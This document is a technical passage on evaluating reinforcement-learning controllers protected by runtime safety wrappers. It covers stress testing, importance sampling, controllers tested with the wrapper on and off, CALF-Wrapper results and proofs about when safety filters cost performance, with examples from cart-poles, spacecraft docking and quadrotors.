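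### Random sampling and deliberate search

Random runs estimate how often a controller fails under the sampled conditions. They can miss a failure that requires a particular sequence of disturbances.

Wang and colleagues demonstrated this in 2019 on a linearised cart-pole controlled by a neural network. They added an error of up to 0.07 degrees to the measured angle of the pole. In a million time steps with random errors, the pole never strayed more than 0.07 degrees from upright. They then designed a sequence of 2,500 errors, each of the full 0.07 degrees, using the linear model to choose the signs that would push the final angle furthest from upright. This excited the system's resonance, and the pole reached 0.44 degrees.

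The angles are small, but the pole would have stayed within a limit of 0.2 degrees during the million random steps and exceeded it under the designed sequence. A search like this gives only a lower bound on the worst case. Wang and colleagues also proved that errors of this size could not push the pole beyond 0.70 degrees, so the worst case for their model lies between 0.44 and 0.70 degrees.

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) simulated a commercial self-driving truck while another vehicle cut in ahead of it, and added noise to the other vehicle's perceived position. None of the 2,000 random runs produced a collision, which limits the collision probability under that noise model to 0.15%. They then trained two search methods for 1,000 episodes each and tested each on 300 more.

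The first method, adaptive stress testing, uses reinforcement learning to search for likely noise that causes a collision. It produced a collision in 94.6% of its test episodes, a figure that measures how often the search succeeds rather than how often the truck would crash in normal driving. The second method trains a diffusion model on the noise sequences that bring the vehicles closest together, and it produced nine collisions in 300. The noise in the first method's collisions was much less likely than the noise in the second's, which was about as likely as the noise in the random runs. Five of the nine collisions were avoidable, so they counted as planner failures. In the other four, the truck could not have braked hard enough.

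Importance sampling connects the two approaches by searching for dangerous starts and then correcting for oversampling them. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) use it to test a supposedly safe set of starts for a car braking behind another. They calculated the set assuming the car could brake at 8 metres per second squared, but the simulated car could brake at only 3.

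If the failures fill 1% of such a set, and the evaluator draws half of the starts from that part and half uniformly from the whole set, about 505 of 1,000 runs fail instead of 10. The evaluator has then sampled that part 50.5 times as often as uniform sampling would, so each failure gets a weight of 1/50.5, and the estimate is again 1%. In the braking test, the error of the bound shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for ordinary sampling. But this advantage depends on finding the failures. If 300 runs drawn half and half all succeed, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is 5.8%, compared with 1% for 300 ordinary runs.

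Even a search combined with sampling does not cover every case. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) points out that neither failure estimates nor stress tests guarantee performance, because they do not cover every possible scenario.

### A minimum design

The evaluator should finalize the controller, R and the definition of failure before drawing any test runs. The evaluator needs at least two sets of starts, one drawn uniformly from R and one from normal operation, and should score them separately. If R has few state variables, a third set near the boundary is worthwhile, because uniform starts rarely fall there.

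Each run should end when the machine enters a set of states from which convergence is proven, breaks a limit or reaches the time limit. Runs still undecided at the time limit count as failures. The time limit is long enough if doubling it hardly changes the score. Under random disturbances, however, the failure probability may keep rising with time, and the score then applies only to the stated time limit.

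To claim a failure probability below 1%, the evaluator needs at least 299 runs for each controller on each set of starting states. The evaluator should fix the number of runs in advance unless the test is anytime-valid. Every pass rate should have a binomial confidence limit, and every score per time step should have a confidence interval calculated from one value per run.

Retraining the same network with a different random seed can produce a different controller, so the evaluator should test several. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) trained three controllers, used a pilot with 16 evaluation seeds to define success, and specified the final 256 seeds before the evaluation. Three training seeds are enough to reveal a large spread but too few to show that the training method is reliable. If all three controllers pass, the chance that the next one fails could still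 be as high as 63%.

The search for the worst case needs its own budget, and its results should be reported separately, with the size and likelihood of the disturbance that caused each failure. *DreamTest* (2026) warns that failures recorded during training may no longer occur with the final controller, and that searches starting from known failures tend to find the same ones again. It therefore reruns each case with the final controller and counts only new failures.

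## Separating the learned controller's safety from the fallback's

A perfect safety score with the wrapper on is weak evidence that the learned controller itself is safe. Inside an accurate look-ahead wrapper, the scalar controller that steers to zero and the one that always pushes outward both score 100% on strict safety. The score does support the soundness of R, the model and the switching logic.

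To judge the controller itself, an evaluator has to test it with the wrapper off. Training inside a wrapper can produce a controller that works only there. Suppose the scalar machine is at 1.5 during training and the controller proposes +0.5. The wrapper applies −0.2 instead, and the state moves to 1.45. If the training program stores the proposal with this outcome, the controller learns from data in which an outward push of +0.5 brings the machine closer to zero. Every other push that the wrapper rejects at 1.5 has the same outcome, so nothing in the data discourages such pushes.

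### The four-cell comparison

The evaluator trains one group of controllers with the wrapper and another without it, then tests both groups with the wrapper on and off, which gives four combinations. The tests should use the same starting states and random seeds, and the controllers must not change during testing.

| Scores to compare | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Trained without the wrapper: tested on and off | What the wrapper adds to an ordinary controller |
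| Trained with the wrapper: tested on and off | How much of this controller's score comes from the wrapper |
| Tested off: trained with and without | What training in the wrapper did to the controller itself |
| Tested on: trained with and without | What training in the wrapper did to the complete system |

Any weak controller does worse without a wrapper, so a drop in performance when the wrapper is removed does not by itself show that training in the wrapper made the controller dependent on it. To isolate the effect of training, the evaluator subtracts the drop in the first row from the drop in the second.

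Tests with the wrapper off should run in simulation whenever leaving R could injure someone or damage the machine. This applies to a delivery robot on a public pavement, but not to a small laboratory pendulum, which can fall without doing harm.

An evaluator can partly measure the learned controller's safety on real hardware by leaving the wrapper on and stopping scoring at the first override. Until then, the run is the same as it would be with the wrapper off. If the wrapper's model is accurate, the share of runs without an override is a lower bound on the share that would have stayed in R without the wrapper. Phan and colleagues use this stopping rule in simulation, ending a test run at the first action that would take the machine out of the recoverable region.

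### The 880-agent study

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 controllers, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, wrapper, training method and learning algorithm. They then tested each controller 100 times with the wrapper on and off.

In one task, the controller has to keep a pendulum within 1 radian of upright for 200 steps. The other two are docking tasks, one in two dimensions and one in three, in which a spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 metres from another and has to come within 20 metres of it at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The wrapper enforces a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft approaches, from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres.

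The wrapper is either a switch to a fallback or a filter that changes the action as little as possible. Each has an explicit version, which checks against a predefined safe set, and an implicit version, which simulates the fallback to test whether it could still keep the machine safe. The pendulum task uses only the implicit switch.

Two training methods do without the wrapper, and one of these subtracts a penalty for every step that breaks a limit. Three methods use the wrapper:

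- The plain method stores the controller's proposal with the outcome of the wrapper's action, as in the scalar example.
- The penalty method does the same but subtracts a penalty for each intervention, which is 1 for the pendulum and 0.001 for docking.
- The corrected-action method stores the wrapper's action in place of the proposal.

The learning algorithms are PPO, which learns from the current controller's actions, and SAC, which also reuses older data. The table shows PPO's results for two-dimensional docking with the implicit switch. The return is the total reward per run.

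| Training | Docked, on / off | Return, on / off | Intervention rate, on | Steps breaking a limit, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wrapper | 73.4% / 26.6% | 1.7 / −22.1 | 30% | 45% |
| No wrapper, penalty | 91.0% / 92.7% | 2.2 / 2.1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Wrapper | 92.0% / 34.1% | 2.0 / −22.4 | 28% | 84% |
| Wrapper, penalty | 73.1% / 46.0% | 1.8 / −18.0 | 18% | 36% |
| Wrapper, corrected action | 2.3% / 0.0% | −1.4 / −27.1 | 65% | 68% |

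Hamilton and colleagues call a controller dependent if its return and success rate fall significantly without the wrapper, and they state that only controllers trained with a wrapper can become dependent. This test is not enough, because the docking rate of controllers trained without the wrapper or a penalty (first row) also falls by 47 percentage points when the wrapper is off. The drop is 58 points for those trained with the wrapper, so training with it accounts for only about 11 points. With ten controllers per row, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

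The rows with penalties are stronger evidence. When run without the wrapper, the controllers trained with it dock half as often as those trained without it, and they break a limit on 36% of steps instead of 0.1%. However, the penalty for breaking the speed limit was at least 0.1 per step, a hundred times the 0.001 penalty for an intervention. A controller that relied on the wrapper for a whole run of 1,000 steps would be penalized no more than for one crash. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

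The same imbalance makes the return a poor measure of how much the controller depends on the wrapper. The tests also penalized each step over the limit by at least 0.1 and each intervention by 0.001, so turning the wrapper off lowers the return even if the controller behaves no worse.

### Where dependence appeared

Dependence varied with the type of wrapper. This table shows the PPO controllers that trained in the wrapper with a penalty.

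| Wrapper | 2D: docked, on / off | 2D: steps breaking a limit, off | 3D: docked, on / off | 3D: steps breaking a limit, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit switch | 88.2% / 89.2% | 0.2% | 93.6% / 93.3% | 0.2% |
| Implicit switch | 73.1% / 46.0% | 36% | 89.0% / 91.9% | 0.2% |
| Explicit filter | 93.3% / 79.7% | 39% | 88.6% / 89.1% | 0.9% |
| Implicit filter | 94.8% / 76.9% | 43% | 2.9% / 0.0% | 88% |

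Only the explicit switch produced independent controllers in both docking tasks, and Hamilton and colleagues recommend it for training, but the penalty was essential. Without the penalty, controllers trained with the explicit switch in two dimensions broke a limit on 67% of steps when the wrapper was off, although they docked on 83% of runs, compared with 85% with the wrapper on. Success rates alone would make these controllers look independent, so an on/off comparison also needs a safety score.

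The implicit filter in three dimensions failed in a different way. When controllers were trained with a penalty instead of a wrapper, they docked in 80% of runs with the filter off but in only 3% with it on, because the filter overrode them at every step. In this case, testing with the filter off revealed a fault in the wrapper.

The clearest case of dependence on the wrapper comes from the pendulum tests. With the wrapper on, PPO controllers trained on corrected actions kept the pendulum within the limit for all 200 steps in every test, and the wrapper intervened about 28 times per run. Without it, they lasted 65 steps on average. SAC controllers trained on corrected actions lasted all 200 steps without the wrapper, so training on corrected actions does not always cause dependence.

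Hamilton and colleagues found dependence more often with PPO than with SAC. But SAC controllers docked on at most 6% of two-dimensional runs in any cell, so their success rate could hardly fall, and broken limits are more informative. With the implicit switch and no penalty, SAC controllers tested alone broke a limit on 62% of steps if they were trained in the wrapper and 32% if they were trained without it.

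Overall, the study supports training with penalties and no wrapper where unsafe exploration does no harm, as in simulation. If training itself has to be safe, the best option tested is a wrapper with a penalty for interventions. Hamilton and colleagues reach the same conclusion.

### When two cells are missing

Many evaluations fill only two of the four cells. In *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues (2024) trained ten controllers with a filter and ten without one to fly around another spacecraft and inspect its surface. The filter enforces limits on distance, speed, orientation, temperature and battery charge. They tested every controller on the same 100 cases, but only in the configuration it had trained in.

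The controllers without the filter broke at least one limit, mostly the speed limit, on 4.7% of steps. The controllers with the filter did so on 0.2% of steps, when limits conflicted and the filter had to relax one. Both groups inspected almost the whole target, but the group with the filter used about 46% more fuel, measured as total change in velocity.

These results are good evidence that the filtered system is safer, but they cannot show whether the filter achieved this alone or whether training with it also changed the controllers. Adding the filter to the controllers trained without it would show how much it can improve their safety, and removing it from those trained with it would show whether they depend on it. The second test matters because Dunlap and colleagues stored the controller's proposed action even when the filter had changed it, and their reward did not penalize interventions.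 In the 880-agent study, controllers trained this way often broke limits when they ran without the filter.

More recent work often reports interventions during training instead. In the 2026 SafeExplorer experiments, the recovery policy had stopped intervening on HalfCheetah and Ant by the end of training. This is encouraging because a wrapper that never intervenes leaves a run unchanged, but the finding applies only to the conditions of those runs.

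### A controller that was safe until the task changed

Even a perfect score with the wrapper off can be fragile. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) trained a network to drive a cart slowly to the right while keeping its pole within 0.15 radians of upright. The wrapper, which Bastani calls a shield, predicts the next state under the network's action. It then simulates the fallback from there for up to 100 steps to check that the fallback could safely bring the cart-pole into a region where a simple stabilising controller can hold it.

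In tests of 200 steps, the length used in training, the network was 100% safe both with and without the shield. Bastani then extended the runs to 1,000 steps and changed nothing else about the task. The network remained 100% safe with the shield, but its safety without the shield fell to essentially zero. Each figure comes from 100 random runs.

Bastani defines the safety score as the share of visited states that are safe, but a score near zero does not fit that definition. If the network was safe for the first 200 steps of a 1,000-step run, it should score at least 20%. The figure may instead count whole runs, in which case nearly every run eventually broke the limit. Either way, the network had not learned to keep the pole up indefinitely, and neither the short tests nor the shielded ones revealed this failure. An evaluator should repeat the test with the shield off for every change in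 conditions that the safety claim covers.

### Learning from interventions

Each intervention is useful training data because it marks a state in which the learned controller proposed a dangerous action. Phan and colleagues tested two ways of learning from interventions, using a pendulum on a cart. In one, the wrapper replaced each unrecoverable action, the algorithm learned from the replacement, and the run continued. In the other, the algorithm learned from the original action with a penalty, and the fallback ended the run safely.

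The experiment trained controllers for a million steps with each of two algorithms and then tested them from 1,000 starts. Controllers trained on data in which the fallback's actions replaced their dangerous ones proposed an unrecoverable action in every test, after about 15 steps on average. Those trained with penalties never did so in 500 steps. Controllers trained with random recoverable actions as the replacements also failed in every test. The penalty method changed the stored action, the reward and the end of the run all at once, so the experiment cannot show which change mattered most. It does show that a controller can fail in every test if its training data contain none of its own mistakes.

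The Neural Simplex Architecture applies the penalty method while the system is operating. When the fallback takes over, the network continues to calculate actions in what Phan and colleagues call shadow mode, without controlling the machine. At each step, a simulation predicts the state the network's action would have produced, and the training program stores that outcome with a reward or a penalty. In the scalar example, it would store the action +0.5, the predicted state 2.15 and a penalty, even though the real machine moves to 1.45.

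The network retrains on these data for as long as the fallback is in control. For the pendulum and an artificial pancreas, the wrapper returns control to the retrained network once a simulation of the next ten steps shows no new intervention. For a rover, it returns control once the rover is far enough from the switching boundary.

Phan and colleagues measured the benefit with the wrapper off, using the same 1,000 starts before and after retraining.

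| System | Runs with an unrecoverable action, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum on a cart | 976 | 0 |
| Artificial pancreas | 1,000 | 0 |
| Rover among obstacles | 100 | 8 |

The first two results look better than they are because Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained those networks. The rover is the fairer test because its network had already trained for 5 million steps. About 71,000 retraining updates raised the number of runs that reached the target from 865 to 970. Another 3 million steps of ordinary training still left 78 runs with an unrecoverable action. Retraining worked better because it concentrated on states near the switching boundary. But the obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the result may not carry over to a new course.

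A successor to this design controls the voltage of a solar inverter in a small power grid. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy et al., 2022) proves the fallback safe with a barrier certificate, a function of the state that is negative wherever the system is unsafe. If its value is positive when the fallback takes over, it stays positive. The wrapper estimates the value one step ahead and subtracts a bound on the estimate's error. It switches to the fallback if the result is zero or less, or if the state is too close to its operating limits for the error bound to apply. This takes much less computation than calculating every state the grid could reach.

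In simulation, Damare and colleagues searched 100,000 starting states for each of three grid layouts and found 8, 6 and 5 states from which the network alone broke the voltage limit. They then retrained the network on the interventions these states triggered. Their rule returns control to the network only when another switch to the fallback is unlikely for a set number of steps. The retrained networks still failed from some of the states when that number was two, but from none when it was three or four, which kept the fallback in control longer and so produced more training data. Damare and colleagues tested the same states they had used for retraining, so a new search is needed to show that the networks became safer in general.

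They also found that learning from the fallback's actions worked about as well as shadow mode and needed no simulation. In the pendulum experiment, controllers trained on the fallback's actions failed every test. The microgrid network did better, probably because its training data included its own mistakes. It had already trained with penalties, kept its old data, and still received a penalty for the action that triggered each switch.

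Retraining can also introduce new failures, because it may change the controller's behaviour in states where it was already safe. The repair method of Kresse and colleagues avoids this for controllers that divide the state space into cells and apply one fixed action in each. It changes the action only in selected cells and leaves the rest unchanged. If repairs for different failures require different actions in the same cell, the method searches for a combination that satisfies them all.

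They used it to repair unsafe controllers in three tasks, including two-dimensional docking. A successful repair ends with a proof that the controller, without a wrapper, keeps the modelled system safe when it starts from any state in a given set, either indefinitely or for a stated number of steps. This proof is stronger evidence than any number of test runs with the wrapper off, but it applies only as far as the model is accurate. The search can also end without an answer, in which case the controller may still be safe.

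### Replacing, projecting and masking

A switch replaces a dangerous action with the fallback's, and a filter replaces it with the nearest permitted one. A wrapper can also use masking, which removes forbidden actions before the controller selects one. Suppose the scalar machine is at 1.5 and the learned controller can select from −0.5, −0.25, 0, +0.25 and +0.5. A mask removes +0.5, so a controller that would otherwise select +0.5 might select +0.25 instead.

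Intervention rates are not comparable across these methods. In the 880-agent study, PPO controllers trained for two-dimensional docking with a penalty but no wrapper broke a limit only about once per run when they flew alone. The explicit switch overrode controllers trained this way on 0.1% of steps, while the explicit filter changed their actions on 17%. The filter starts correcting before the spacecraft reaches the limit, so most of its interventions did not prevent an immediate violation.

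Masking makes the override rate misleadingly low. The controller never proposes a forbidden action, so the log contains no overrides even if the mask removed the controller's preferred action at every step. To get a comparable figure, the evaluator has to record which action the controller would have chosen without the mask. Testing without the mask is equally important, because the controller never experienced the consequences of the removed actions in training.

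### Does the controller's own score matter?

An engineer could object that only the complete system's score matters, because nobody will run the learned controller without its wrapper. If the wrapper always works, depending on it does no harm. Training in the wrapper can also improve docking performance. Among the controllers in the first docking table that trained without penalties, those that trained in the wrapper docked on 92% of runs with it on, compared with 73% for those that trained without it.

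The fallback's guarantee depends on an accurate model, working sensors and a timely switch. In SOTER's drone simulations, all 34 crashes happened because the computer did not run the fallback in time. A controller that needs the fallback more often is more exposed to such faults.

In the docking results, two groups of controllers had similar scores for the complete system but relied on the fallback to very different degrees. With the wrapper on, controllers trained in it without a penalty docked on 92% of runs and needed 137 overrides per run. Controllers trained outside it with a penalty docked on 91% of runs and needed 0.6 overrides per run. If each override had an independent one-in-a-million chance of failing, a test of 100 runs would almost certainly find no failed overrides in either group. Over 10,000 runs, the expected number of failed overrides would be 1.4 for the first group and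 0.006 for the second.

Real failures are often not independent. If the fallback's model is wrong about icy roads, for example, every override on ice may fail. Safety then depends on what the learned controller does on ice, which an off test on dry roads does not measure. The evaluator also needs to run the off test under the conditions that would make the fallback fail.

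## Weighing safety against performance

The operating curve shows how a trigger's setting affects safety and how often the fallback takes over. The setting also affects performance, meaning how well the machine does its job. Plotting performance against safety at several settings shows how much performance drops as safety increases.

Suppose a delivery robot drives for 1,000 steps. It covers one unit of distance per step under the learned controller and 0.2 under the slower fallback. With invented counts, five settings might give these results, with performance as a share of the distance covered without a wrapper:

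| Trigger | Steps under the fallback | Performance | Strict | Excluded | Unassisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0 | 100% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Late | 50 | 96% | 96% | 98.9% | 94% |
| Medium | 80 | 93.6% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Early | 400 | 68% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Always on | 1,000 | 20% | 100% | undefined | 0% |

The late trigger lowers performance by 4 points and raises strict safety by 4 points. The medium trigger lowers performance by another 2.4 points and raises strict safety by another 4, to 100%. Earlier triggers lower performance further without improving strict safety, so the curve on a plot of performance against strict safety drops straight down from there. The medium trigger therefore performs best among the settings that keep every step in R.

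A plot against the unassisted safe fraction spreads out the settings that share a strict score of 100%. It also has a useful reference line. If the learned controller never leaves R, performance equals

u + 0.2(1 − u),

where u is the unassisted safe fraction, because the fallback drives on all other steps. The medium, early and always-on triggers lie on this line. The late trigger lies 0.8 points above it, and the robot without a wrapper lies 6.4 points above it. This extra performance comes entirely from steps on which the learned controller drove outside R.

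The evaluator needs both plots because the robot's unassisted safe fraction is 92% both without a wrapper and with the medium trigger, but only the medium trigger keeps the robot in R throughout. To compare two learned controllers, the evaluator draws a curve for each. If the curves cross, the choice of controller depends on how much safety the operator requires.

### What a single score rewards

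Excluded safety can be 100% even when the fallback drives almost all the time, so an engineer who tunes the trigger only for that score has no reason to stop at the medium setting. If the engineer goes past it, the robot may cover barely a fifth of the distance.

Tuning for performance alone leads to the opposite mistake, since the best setting is then to turn the wrapper off. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) gives an example in which a simulated vehicle had to follow a winding reference path while staying within 1.8 metres of the centre of its lane. A controller trained with a small penalty for violations and the paper's own controller, which has a safety filter, both had an average sideways error of 0.53 metres. The filtered controller stayed within the limits in all 10,000 test episodes, but the other did so in only 1.8% of them.

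### CALF-Wrapper

CALF-Wrapper has an explicit setting for how much to trust the learned controller. *A universal policy wrapper with guarantees* (Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues, 2025) introduced the wrapper, and *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, November 2026) extended it. CALF stands for "Critic as Lyapunov Function". A critic is a network, trained alongside the controller, that estimates how much reward the controller will collect from a given state onwards.

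The wrapper stores the critic's value for the starting state as a benchmark. At each step t, it applies these rules:

- If the critic's value for the current state is at least ν above the benchmark, the learned controller acts and this value becomes the new benchmark.
- Otherwise, the learned controller still acts with probability pλᵗ, where p is the relaxation probability and λ is a decay factor below 1.
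- In all other cases, the fallback acts.

In the 2026 version, the fallback also acts whenever the machine is in the goal set, the region it has to reach and stay in.

Suppose the benchmark is −100 and ν is 1. If the system reaches a state valued at −98, the learned controller chooses the next action and the benchmark rises to −98. If the next state is valued at −97.5, the improvement of 0.5 is less than ν, so the learned controller acts only if the random draw allows it.

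The critic can approve the learned controller only a limited number of times. For example, if the critic's values cannot exceed 0, a benchmark that starts at −100 and rises by at least 1 with each approval can rise at most 100 times. The random approvals also stop eventually, because their probabilities add up to a finite number, p/(1 − λ). From some point on, the fallback acts alone, so the wrapper reaches the goal with at least the probability guaranteed for the fallback.

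That point may come long after a test has ended. The 2025 tests used λ = 0.9999, which leaves the probability at 90% of its initial value after 1,000 steps. Bolychev and colleagues compared three modes on a pendulum and on a cart-pole that had to swing its pole up, with 30 trials each:

- With p = 0 (conservative), the machine reached the goal in every trial at every training stage and earned more reward than under the fallback alone. In the middle and late stages, it earned less than in the other modes.
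- With p = 0.5 (balanced), it did badly with an early controller but reached the goal and earned more than the conservative mode with a late one.
- With p = 0.95 (brave), its reward stayed close to the learned controller's own. It missed the goal in some early and middle trials but reached it in every late one.

Malaniya and colleagues added two navigation tasks and tested six modes, with 100 trials for each combination. The conservative mode again had no random approvals. The other five started with p = 1 and used different decay factors, chosen so that the random rule alone would give the learned controller 10%, 35%, 50%, 70% or 95% of an episode. The three training stages are saved controllers with low, middle and high reward. The table shows the average return (total reward) and the share of pendulum trials that ended in the goal set.

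| Mode | Low-reward controller | Middle-reward controller | High-reward controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback alone | −373 / 100% | −373 / 100% | −373 / 100% |
| Conservative | −372 / 100% | −254 / 100% | −215 / 100% |
| Guarded (10%) | −376 / 100% | −258 / 100% | −203 / 100% |
| Moderate (35%) | −527 / 99% | −387 / 99% | −215 / 100% |
| Balanced (50%) | −675 / 72% | −482 / 94% | −220 / 100% |
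| High (70%) | −889 / 12% | −592 / 44% | −274 / 92% |
| Almost open (95%) | −1,051 / 2% | −674 / 3% | −306 / 84% |
| Learned controller alone | −1,096 / 0% | −703 / 0% | −341 / 77% |

Safety and performance hardly conflict here. With the high-reward controller, the guarded mode earned more reward than either controller alone and always reached the goal. Relying more on the learned controller reduced both the reward and how often the system reached the goal.

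The other tasks show why both figures are necessary. In one, a robot heading for the goal can earn a bonus of 50 by intercepting a moving treasure. With the high-reward controller, the return was nearly the same in the balanced mode (34.3) and the high mode (34.0), but the share of trials that ended in the goal fell from 98% to 6%. The bonus probably dominates the return, so a robot that finishes just outside the goal loses very little.

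In the other task, an underwater vehicle must reach an opening while avoiding a contaminated zone. With the low-reward controller, the conservative mode had a return of −1,148, compared with −660 for the fallback alone. The conservative mode therefore does not always improve on the fallback, although it did in the 2025 tests. The vehicle still reached the opening in every trial.

That last result shows the limit of the guarantee, which covers reaching a goal, not avoiding harm. The wrapper has no rule against entering the contaminated zone on the way. The 2025 paper describes the setting as a balance between performance and safety, but Malaniya and colleagues state that their results do not establish collision avoidance or any other constraint. The guarantee also assumes that the fallback can reach the goal from every state. The scalar machine violates this assumption because its fallback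 fails from 2 onwards. A learned controller could push the state past 2 while its critic showed an improvement.

With the high-reward controller, the underwater vehicle spent 79% of its steps under the fallback even in the almost open mode, probably because the fallback always holds the vehicle at the goal once it arrives. An evaluator should count the steps spent holding at the goal separately from corrections on the way there.

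*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) notes that an optimal switching rule may not exist when the rule has to guarantee reaching a target. For example, suppose every step under the learned controller earns a reward and the fallback must eventually bring the machine home. Delaying the switch by another step always earns more, but delaying it forever breaks the guarantee, so no switching time is best. A requirement to avoid unsafe states does not cause this problem. Miller and colleagues show that, in their finite-state model of the machine, an optimal safe rule exists and needs only the current state.

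### When a filter costs nothing

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, proves that under certain conditions a safety filter does not limit what a controller can learn, although engineers often assume it does.

Let Ω be the viability kernel, the set of states from which some controller can keep the machine safe forever. A perfect filter changes an action only if that action could take the machine out of Ω, and replaces it with one that keeps the machine in Ω. According to the theorem, a controller trained to be optimal with this filter, and then used with it, performs as well in the long run as the best controller that never breaks a limit.

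The filter leaves every safe action unchanged, so the best safe controller is still available during training and earns the same reward. The filter also turns any other controller into a safe one, so no controller can earn more reward with the filter than the best safe controller does.

The result has several assumptions:

- A perfect filter exists and does not change over time.
- Every run starts in Ω.
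- The machine's dynamics and the reward rule do not change, and rewards are bounded.
- The learning algorithm finds the optimum on ordinary problems of this kind.

The theorem uses the best *safe* controller as its benchmark, so requiring safety can still reduce performance. If the fastest route crosses a forbidden area, every safe controller has to go round it. The theorem also does not cover how long training takes.

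Fallback-based wrappers usually violate the first assumption. On the scalar machine with a learned controller that can push by 0.5, Ω is the interval from −3 to 3, but the wrapper keeps the state within |x| < 2. This doesn't reduce performance if the machine works best at 1.5, but if it works best at 2.5, training inside the wrapper can never find the best safe controller. Hysteresis also violates the assumption, because the wrapper rejects safe actions while it waits to return control.

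Yun and colleagues prove a weaker result, that the optimal controller for a given fallback is the best of those the fallback can certify. It is also the best safe controller overall if the certified set contains the best safe controller. They train a network with an optimisation-based filter on its output, which amounts to learning over a set of safe controllers. The filtered network can approximate any continuous controller in that set. The question is then how much performance is lost by excluding controllers outside the set.

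In the experiments by Oh and colleagues, safety filtering apparently excluded little useful behaviour. A simulated car had to reach a goal among pillars or drive quickly round a circle inside a wall. With one filter, which simulated the fallback before approving each action, the car never broke a limit during training. Final returns matched or exceeded those of unfiltered training on both tasks. The filters were learned approximations, so the experiments did not test the theorem itself. The car was also a favourable case. Stopping makes it safe, so a simple fallback can probably recover from most states from which any controller could.

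### The cost of a small region

The quadrotor experiment by Yun and colleagues measures the benefit of a better fallback. The reference path is a vertical loop with a radius of 1.5 metres, centred 2 metres above the ground, and the aircraft must stay below a 3-metre ceiling. The top of the loop is half a metre above the ceiling, so no safe controller can follow the path exactly.

Near a steady hover, the fallback uses a linear controller to hold the quadrotor inside a small certified set. Elsewhere, it uses a learned policy to steer the quadrotor into that set. During training, the policy receives a reward of βᴺ, with β below 1, if the quadrotor reaches the set safely after N steps, and nothing if it breaks a limit first. The policy therefore learns to reach the set safely and, where possible, quickly.

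The learned part does not need its own safety proof, because at every step the filter simulates the fallback from the current state and permits only actions that preserve a safe route into the certified set. A bad policy would shrink the recoverable region but would not make the system unsafe, provided the model is accurate.

The fallback could recover from 84% of relevant test states with the learned policy, up from 60% with a hand-designed one. Near the ceiling, where the loop needs the most room, the share rose from 35.5% to 69.3%. The average position error fell from 1.34 to 0.59 metres. With either fallback, all ten training seeds stayed below the ceiling in all 1,000 of their test episodes.

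Only the fallback changed, so more than half of the original error came from a region that was too small. The limits themselves make some error unavoidable. If the quadrotor followed the loop perfectly below the ceiling and flew along the ceiling directly beneath the rest, its root-mean-square error over one loop at constant speed would be 0.19 metres. The same calculation for the vehicle in its lane, whose reference swings 2.5 metres to each side, gives 0.35 metres over whole swings.

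| Error | Quadrotor position | Vehicle's sideways position |
|---|---|---|
| With the hand-designed fallback | 1.34 m | 0.97 m |
| With the learned fallback | 0.59 m | 0.53 m |
| Minimum imposed by the limit | 0.19 m | 0.35 m |

The minimum does not account for the limits of the motors and steering, so the lowest achievable error is higher than this minimum. The remaining gap could also come from imperfect training or from states that the learned fallback still misses.

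Yun and colleagues also tested adding the filter only after training. The quadrotor remained safe, but its tracking was 41–45% worse than when it had trained with the filter. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only controllers trained with the filter. However, when the filter was removed from the controller trained with it, no test episode was safe.

A simulated robot arm provides a second measure of the performance lost by using a small region. In *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) simulated an arm that had to reach a point near obstacles. Its controller plans a short way ahead and requires part of each plan to lie in a learned safe set. If it can no longer find such a plan, it performs a safe abort, bringing the arm to a stop before restarting the task. They reported the controller's cost as a percentage above the cost of a plan optimised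 over the whole task.

The safety margin shrinks the safe set to allow for errors in the network that describes it. Increasing the margin reduced failures, and the best method failed in fewer than 2% of 400 runs once the margin exceeded 30%. Larger margins also caused more safe aborts, often far from the target, and raised the extra cost from about 15% to about 18%. A controller that required every plan to end at a standstill, which in effect limited its safe set to states at rest, never failed, but its extra cost always exceeded 30%.

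Safety accounts for less than half of the 15% extra cost. A controller with no safe set had a slightly higher extra cost, because it often overshot the target. The larger margin therefore added about 3 points, whereas shrinking the safe set to states at rest added at least 12. These figures include only tasks in which none of the controllers failed, so they may understate how much safety reduces performance on hard tasks.

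### The states in which a filter stays inactive

A wrapper can also waste a large region by intervening too early. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares wrappers by their filter-inactive sets, the states in which a wrapper leaves the main controller's action unchanged. If two wrappers are safe, the one with the larger set is more permissive.

They compare three designs that can use the same fallback:

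- A backup control barrier function is an optimisation-based filter. It simulates the fallback from the current state and limits how fast an action may reduce the safety margin along that path.
- Model predictive shielding, the method Bastani used for the cart-pole, checks whether the fallback could recover after one more step of the main controller.
- Gatekeeper checks many possible switching times and lets the main controller act if at least one of them works.

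Gatekeeper accepts every state that shielding accepts, because a switch after one step is among the options gatekeeper checks. Kim and colleagues prove that it also accepts every state in the interior of the barrier function filter's inactive set, though not necessarily those on the set's edge.

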